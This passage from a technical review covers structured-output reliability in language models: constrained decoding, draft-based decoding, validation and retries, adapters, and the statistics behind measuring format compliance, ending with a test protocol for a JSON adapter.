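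The loss also depends on the model. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when prompted for a structured format. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did well with a JSON mask, and the team suspects that its training for structured output focused on JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so a large loss is not inevitable.

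#### Stricter schemas

A stricter schema can improve answers when it adds correct information. In the name puzzle, one model listed the right letters, o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". When a mask required exactly four letters, the model answered "oyaa". The length requirement raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing JSON alone had no effect. This works only when the developer knows the answer's length in advance.

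Reddy and colleagues got the opposite result on school arithmetic. They report that requiring an integer instead of a string lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score from 81.6% to 63.0%. The 81.6% may be a mistake, because their main results give that score for the 7B version and 73.2% for the 3B, but accuracy fell either way. Nguyen and colleagues also required integers on this benchmark and found no such harm, so a developer should test a stricter schema before relying on it.

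### Writing a draft first

If reasoning inside JSON causes the loss, the model can reason first and format afterward. Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, in which the model first drafts an answer without restrictions. A second pass then includes the draft in the prompt and uses a mask to enforce the schema. With the draft in the prompt, the model mostly has to copy the answer, and the tokens that the schema requires become more probable.

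The table compares output accuracy in percent under an ordinary mask and with a draft:

| Model | School arithmetic, mask | With draft | Competition mathematics, mask | With draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The method can't do much better than its drafts. When a competition mathematics draft was wrong, the final answer was right at most 3.3% of the time. The second pass kept the answer from a correct draft in only 73 to 84% of cases, which is surprisingly low for a step that mostly copies and may be due to the same LaTeX problem. Some of the gain comes from writing more text. With both methods limited to 900 tokens in total, the advantage for Llama 3.1 8B was 3.6 points.

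Lee and colleagues found that answering first and reformatting in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened only two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the engine starts masking.

### Why the reported delays differ so much

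Galeone and colleagues found that constrained decoding made replies take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as free prose. Chavan measured a slowdown of only 1.6 to 3.7% for most models with XGrammar, and 9 to 13% with Outlines. The two studies measured different things. The time for one reply is roughly

$$T = c + n(t + m)$$

where $c$ is the time to compile the schema, $n$ the number of tokens, $t$ the model's time per token and $m$ the engine's time per token. Chavan reported tokens per second, which mainly shows how large $m$ is relative to $t$. Galeone and colleagues measured the whole reply on a cloud server, so their figure also depends on its length.

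Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds per token and the mask adds 0.5 milliseconds. A 200-token reply then takes 4.1 seconds instead of 4.0. If the mask causes the model to ramble until it reaches a 512-token limit, the reply takes 10.5 seconds. Compiling the schema for 5 seconds raises the total to 15.5 seconds, nearly four times the original. In Chavan's tests, Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema and XGrammar took a few milliseconds, but a server can store the compiled schema and reuse it.

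Masking can also slow down batched decoding, because a GPU can compute the next token for many replies at once but each reply needs its own mask. When Reddy and colleagues ran 500 problems in batches, the masked runs, which also used XGrammar, took 2.4 to 10.6 times as long as the unmasked ones. A simple engine also has to check every token in the vocabulary at each step, and Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens. Li and colleagues avoid this by preparing the masks in advance, which brings total speed close to that of unconstrained decoding. Their gains were largest for small models and large batches.

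This explanation is an inference, because neither Chavan nor Galeone and colleagues broke their delays down in this way. But a large slowdown isn't inherent to constrained decoding. *JSONSchemaBench* reports that it can speed up generation by 50%. This is possible because an engine can insert a field name directly when the schema allows nothing else.

### Checking the output and asking again

A validator checks finished outputs, so it can apply rules that are impractical to write into a grammar, such as that the items on a receipt must add up to the total. If the validator rejects an output, the program can call the model again, usually with the error message in the prompt.

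If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and three attempts, that is 99.9%, at an average of 1.11 calls per request. But failures often depend on the prompt. Suppose 8% of prompts always fail and the others pass 97.8% of the time. The first attempt still succeeds about 90% of the time, but retries can't raise the total above 92%. Gemma wrapped every reply to the handwritten prompt in a code fence, so retrying the same prompt wouldn't have helped.

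The four remedies differ in what they guarantee and what they require:

| Remedy | Guarantee of form | Cost per call | Access needed | Constraints covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | Extra input tokens | Any model | Anything that words can describe |
| Constrained decoding | Yes, if the reply finishes and the engine supports the schema | From a saving to a severalfold delay | Control of decoding, or a provider that offers it | What a grammar can express |
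| Validation and retry | Blocks bad outputs, but some requests may get no answer | One extra call per retry | Any model | What a program can check |
| Adapter | None | None if merged, small if attached | The weights, or a provider's training service | What the examples teach |

### An adapter and a mask together

A direct comparison would test the same model on the same task with an adapter, with constrained decoding, with both and with neither. Few such studies exist, if any. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025), which trains a model to follow schemas, describes constrained decoding as an alternative that guarantees the format but complicates the setup and adds a slight delay. Khaybullina's adapter removed nearly all the invalid JSON that remained when the prompt included the schema. Constrained decoding might have done much the same without any training, but the study didn't test it.

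There is a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning and constrained decoding to work well together. Reddy and colleagues measure how much a mask distorts the model's probabilities at each step by $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. When the schema allows only one token, this distortion equals that token's term in the supervised fine-tuning loss, so training on formatted examples directly reduces it.

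A prompt that states the format also makes the required tokens more probable, as does a draft, so an adapter may add little to a model that already has a good prompt and constrained decoding. An adapter is more likely to help where the schema leaves the model a choice, such as whether to make the second function call that Qwen3 0.6B left out. The training examples would then have to show when a second call is needed, which goes beyond fixing a format.

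## How the reliability of a format fix is measured

Average compliance on a test set only partly measures reliability. A model that scores 97% may fail at random on any prompt, or always fail on a few kinds of prompt and never on the rest. Measuring reliability more fully requires separate tests with repeated samples of one prompt, reworded prompts, new inputs, new training runs and long chains of calls.

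### From one call to many

If each call follows the required format with probability $p$ and the calls are independent, all $n$ calls follow it with probability $p^n$. At 97% compliance, a job that needs 20 calls finishes without a format failure about 54% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs without a format failure, the model would need 99.95% compliance on each call.

The 97% is an estimate. Suppose a developer tests 300 prompts and 291 outputs pass. A standard 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from 94.4% to 98.4%, so the chance that all 20 calls in a job pass could be from just under a third to just under three quarters.

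A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate may still be about 1%. Each failure that does occur raises the number of trials needed:

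| Failures observed | Trials needed to show 99% compliance | Trials needed to show 99.9% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Khaybullina's financial adapter failed once in 600 tests when the prompt included the schema, so its true failure rate could be as high as 0.8%. A 20-call job would succeed 97% of the time at the observed rate but only 85% of the time at 0.8%. Chavan's masked models each had no failures on 14 tasks, which by itself rules out only failure rates above 19%. A mask blocks invalid tokens by design, which is a better reason to trust it than this test result.

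### Failures that cluster on certain prompts

These calculations assume that one trial's result tells us nothing about the next. Repeated samples of the same prompt violate this assumption. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, sampled ten replies to each of IFEval's 541 prompts and counted the prompts on which all ten passed. They also counted the prompts that a model passed in ten different versions, which the next subsection describes. The third column below shows what independent failures would produce:

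| Model | One reply passes | All ten replies pass, if independent | All ten replies pass, measured | All ten versions pass, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

The third column is approximate because the single replies always used the most probable token, while the ten samples included random variation. But this difference in sampling is far too small to explain the gap. Llama failed in 7.9% of the single replies, and only 14.4% of prompts had any failure in ten samples. If its average failure rate was the same in both tests, it failed about 55% of the time on that 14.4% of prompts and almost never on the rest.

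Clustering makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. If a developer samples $m$ replies to each of $k$ prompts, and results on the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. The Llama figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5. At that value, 30 replies to each of 100 prompts are worth about 194 trials rather than 3,000, and a clean result shows a failure rate below 1.5% rather than 0.1%. A test without failures provides no estimate of $\rho$, so it is safest to count each prompt once.

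Retries are less useful when a prompt that has failed once is likely to fail again. With 97% compliance and one retry per call, a 20-call job would succeed 98% of the time if failures were independent, but only 72% of the time if a prompt that has failed once fails again 55% of the time. Dong and colleagues found a similar limit when they sampled many replies and used a checker to select one that passed. Results improved considerably at first but leveled off at about 12 samples.

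The success rate of a job that chains several calls depends on whether those calls tend to fail together. If a job makes 20 calls and each has an independent 3% chance of failing, about 54% of jobs succeed. If every call in a job concerns the same document, and the failures come from the 3% of documents that break every call, 97% of jobs succeed, but the same users get the failures each time. A call can also affect later ones directly, for instance when its malformed output becomes part of the next prompt. Measuring these effects requires running complete jobs and counting how many succeed.

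### Reworded prompts and small changes

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, a benchmark that adds nine variants to each IFEval prompt. Three of them reword the request, three add another format requirement that the checker ignores, and three change the task or the details of the constraint, such as 450 words instead of 400. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of IFEval prompts for which the model passes the original and all nine variants.

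GPT-5, the best of the 46 models tested, passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%. For Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%. Rankings also differed between the two measures. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10.

For most models, rewording a prompt without changing its content caused fewer failures than adding requirements or changing details. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3 8B, even changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" caused failures on many prompts.

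JSON was one of the less reliable formats. Counting each version of a prompt separately, six strong models, including GPT-5, complied with 92.5% of JSON prompts, but they passed all ten versions of only 56.8% of the original prompts. If failures were independent, the second figure would be about 47%, so the failures were only mildly concentrated in particular prompts, and a prompt that works in one version could well fail in another. These percentages are rough because they are consistent with a set of only 17 original JSON prompts. An extra format requirement may also be particularly hard to combine with JSON. By contrast, the models passed all ten versions of 96.0% of prompts that asked for a title in double angle brackets.

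Dong and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5 7B on 6,623 variants of the IFEval prompts, paired with replies from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checker. Reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to above 45%, but about half of the prompts still had at least one version that failed. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, slightly lowered the score. The training and test prompts were variants of the same 541 originals, and the team removed only exact matches. The experiment therefore shows that an adapter can make a model more reliable on familiar requests, but not that the improvement carries over to new ones.

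The system prompt, which sets a model's general role, also affects reliability. Asking the model to play a persona lowered reliable@10 by as much as 8.2%, and telling it that it was highly skilled at following instructions didn't help. A test should therefore use the same system prompt as the finished product.

### New training runs

A training run depends on its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, an October 2026 comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on prompt-safety classification, shows how much the seed can matter. The team trained a 400-million-parameter model with 15 seeds per method and scored each version by averaging its accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

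The adapters scored between 77.71% and 84.59%, depending on the seed. Full fine-tuning with 15 seeds produced scores between 83.90% and 85.17%. Ten of the 15 adapters scored below the worst fully fine-tuned model. A developer who trained only one adapter could have gotten a score several points higher or lower by chance.

Much of this spread came from the learning rate. After the team chose the best rate for each method on separate validation data, the standard deviation across adapter seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. Adapters then averaged 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which count as equivalent under the study's test. A large spread between seeds can therefore come from poor settings rather than a general weakness of adapters.

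These scores measure classification accuracy, not format compliance, because the model in this comparison picks one of two classes and writes no text. The study also trained versions that write the verdict as a word. Their verdicts were almost always readable, and the upper limit on the unreadable rate was 0.07% for each kind of training, but accuracy still varied by seed. For a one-word format, the seed seems to affect which verdict the model gives much more than whether the verdict is readable.

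Longer outputs were less predictable. When the model also had to give a one-sentence reason, the team excluded one of ten seeds because more than 1% of its outputs reached the length limit. In a JSON task, such outputs would probably be cut off and fail to parse. Twist and colleagues measured the valid reasoning rate, which is a property of form, but they used only two seeds per model in their main tests, too few to estimate the spread across seeds.

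A single training run is a poor guide to a training method's side effects, which can vary even more across seeds than accuracy does. Adapters trained to write only the verdict wrongly flagged an average of 66% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as unsafe, with a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 2 points.

Repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce the result either, because GPU calculations can differ slightly between runs. When the team retrained one adapter with the same seed, the new adapter labeled 132 of 1,709 test prompts differently from the original. Keeping the exact adapter file that passed the tests is therefore safer than relying on the seed to recreate it.

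A developer who will deploy one finished adapter mainly needs thorough tests of that adapter. The spread in results across seeds matters for judging the training method and for any later retraining. A few seeds can miss rare bad runs. If one run in ten goes wrong, five runs with different seeds have only a 41% chance of including a bad one.

### Checker programs and their errors

Every compliance figure depends on the program that accepts or rejects the outputs. The checkers in FormatBench, the ten-task benchmark by Yao and colleagues, read the prompt as well as the reply because requirements can change between requests. In a translation task, for example, one prompt requires "rash" for the German "Exanthem", so the checker rejects a translation that says "exanthema". The caption checker doesn't need the prompt because its length limits are fixed.

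Output can pass a correct checker and still be useless. When asked to write programs in the laboratory language XDL, the instruction-tuned Falcon model gave replies that compiled 54.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-3.5. Yet across all tasks, Falcon had the lowest average compliance of the ten models and GPT-3.5 had the highest. Falcon's XDL programs may have been simpler and less relevant to the request, as were those from the adapter trained on XDL alone.

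#### Errors in IFEval

IFEval, published in 2023, shows how errors get into a widely used checker. Dong and colleagues found several kinds:

- One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the checker could count only the letters a to z.
- Another prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker's settings required it fewer than six times.
- A prompt asked for six asterisks but showed seven in its example.
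- Some prompts were impossible to satisfy, such as one that told the model to repeat a text containing commas and also to avoid commas.

The list of corrections covers 49 prompts, about 9% of the collection. Most of the corrections were small. Of these prompts, 29 asked for all capitals or all lowercase but didn't mention that the reply had to be in English, which the checker also tested. But 11 prompts either contradicted their checker or contained incompatible constraints, so a model that followed instructions perfectly would still lose about two points.

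Such errors matter more as models improve. Let $c$ be the true compliance, $a$ the share of good outputs that the checker rejects and $b$ the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The measured compliance is

$$m = c(1-a) + (1-c)b$$

Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 1% of compliant outputs ($a$) and wrongly accepts 10% of noncompliant ones ($b$). If true compliance is 70%, the checker rejects 27.7% of outputs, and nearly all of those rejections are correct. If true compliance is 99.9%, it rejects about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of those rejections are mistakes, so the measured failure rate mostly reflects the checker's errors. With so few rejections, the developer can read them all. Finding noncompliant outputs that the checker accepts takes more work, such as testing it on deliberately broken examples.

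#### Newer collections

Besides IFBench, several later benchmarks cover what IFEval leaves out. According to the survey by Dong and colleagues, Multi-IF extends IFEval's prompts to multi-turn conversations in several languages, IFScale asks for a business report containing 10 to 500 keywords, and AgentIF uses 707 long instructions from agent applications. FoFo covers formats such as medical reports and uses a language model as the judge. This makes it possible to test formats that are hard to check with a program, but the judge introduces errors.

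A developer who generates new test prompts has to keep them consistent with the checker. IFEval++ did this by giving GPT-5-mini each new prompt with the checker's code and asking whether the two matched. The model caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed cases. On the original IFEval prompts, about one in ten of its warnings was a false alarm.

### Measuring the consistency of structured output

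A pass-or-fail check doesn't show how much two valid outputs differ. A model could return valid JSON ten times for the same invoice and give three different totals. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure such differences. STED, short for semantic tree edit distance, turns each JSON output into a tree in which fields branch into subfields and values. It then matches the branches of two trees, ignoring their order, and adds up the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, weighted by size. Swapping field names with similar meanings, such as "user_name" and "userName", counts as a small change. The result is a similarity score from 0 to 1.

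This makes STED unsuitable as a compliance test. When the team replaced every field name with a synonym, the outputs still had an average similarity of 0.86 to the original. A program that looks for the original names would fail on all of them. STED penalized structural changes much more heavily, with similarities of 0.05 or less when the team flattened nested fields or grouped flat ones.

To summarize repeated outputs, the method divides the standard deviation of their similarities by its largest possible value to get $\hat\sigma$, and then computes

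$$\text{consistency} = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 2\hat\sigma}\right)^{20}$$

The power of 20 makes the score so sensitive that a $\hat\sigma$ of 0.02 lowers it to 0.46. A consistency of 0.66 therefore doesn't mean that 66% of outputs agree. As written, the formula also depends only on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. Ten outputs that differed from one another by the same amount would score 1, as would ten copies of the same wrong answer.

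The measure is still useful for comparing settings. The team tested six models on 75 JSON tasks, with ten runs at each of nine temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score for structure was 0.999, compared with 0.728 for Amazon's Nova Pro, but Claude scored only 0.495 for content. These models are now old, but the gap between Claude's two scores shows that a model's output can keep the same structure while the values change from run to run. Most models were less consistent at higher temperatures.

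*Structure-BiEval* (2026) compares an output with a reference and scores structure and content separately. The structure score counts the insertions, deletions and renamings needed to correct the structure, while the content score doesn't penalize a different field order. If an address appears at the top level instead of under the user it belongs to, the content may be right while the structure is wrong. Separate scores help a developer find the cause of a failure, but a strict parser rejects the output even if the error is small.

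### A test protocol for an adapter

The following protocol combines these tests for a developer who wants an adapter to produce reliable JSON:

1. Set the acceptable failure rate and choose the checker before training. The best checker is the parser and validator that the finished program will use, with the same treatment of code fences. Test it on outputs with known errors.

2. Measure the baselines. Run the original model with the ordinary prompt, with the best available prompt that includes the schema, and with constrained decoding or a few lines of code that remove fences. Then test the adapter with and without the same aids. If the aids alone meet the target, there is no need for an adapter.

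3. Collect test inputs that resemble real requests and share no source documents with the training set. Use each input once for the main test. Use the system prompt, temperature and token limit of the finished product.

4. Test variations separately. Write about ten versions of a few hundred prompts, and report both average compliance and the share of prompts that pass in every version. Add held-out constraints, such as renamed fields, a new schema and a format other than JSON. If the program makes several calls per job, also run complete jobs.

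5. Choose the learning rate on validation data, then train with at least three to five seeds and report every result, including the worst. Run the full test on the adapter that will go into use.

6. Score the answers from before and after training with both a strict and a lenient answer extractor. Where possible, compare versions on the same inputs and count the ones that only one version gets right. If the adapter fixes 12 answers and breaks 3, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

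7. Check for side effects on ordinary conversation, general knowledge, other format instructions and refusals of harmful requests. For a reasoning model, measure the valid reasoning rate in every mode that users can switch on. Repeat these checks for several seeds, since side effects may vary more than compliance does.

8. Read every rejected output and report the number of failures, the number of different inputs and an upper limit on the failure rate. For a target of at most 0.5%, the adapter passes with no failures in 600 inputs, one in 950 or three in 1,550. Choose the number of inputs in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the limit unreliable. If the adapter fails and the developer retrains it on the inputs that went wrong, the next test needs new ones.
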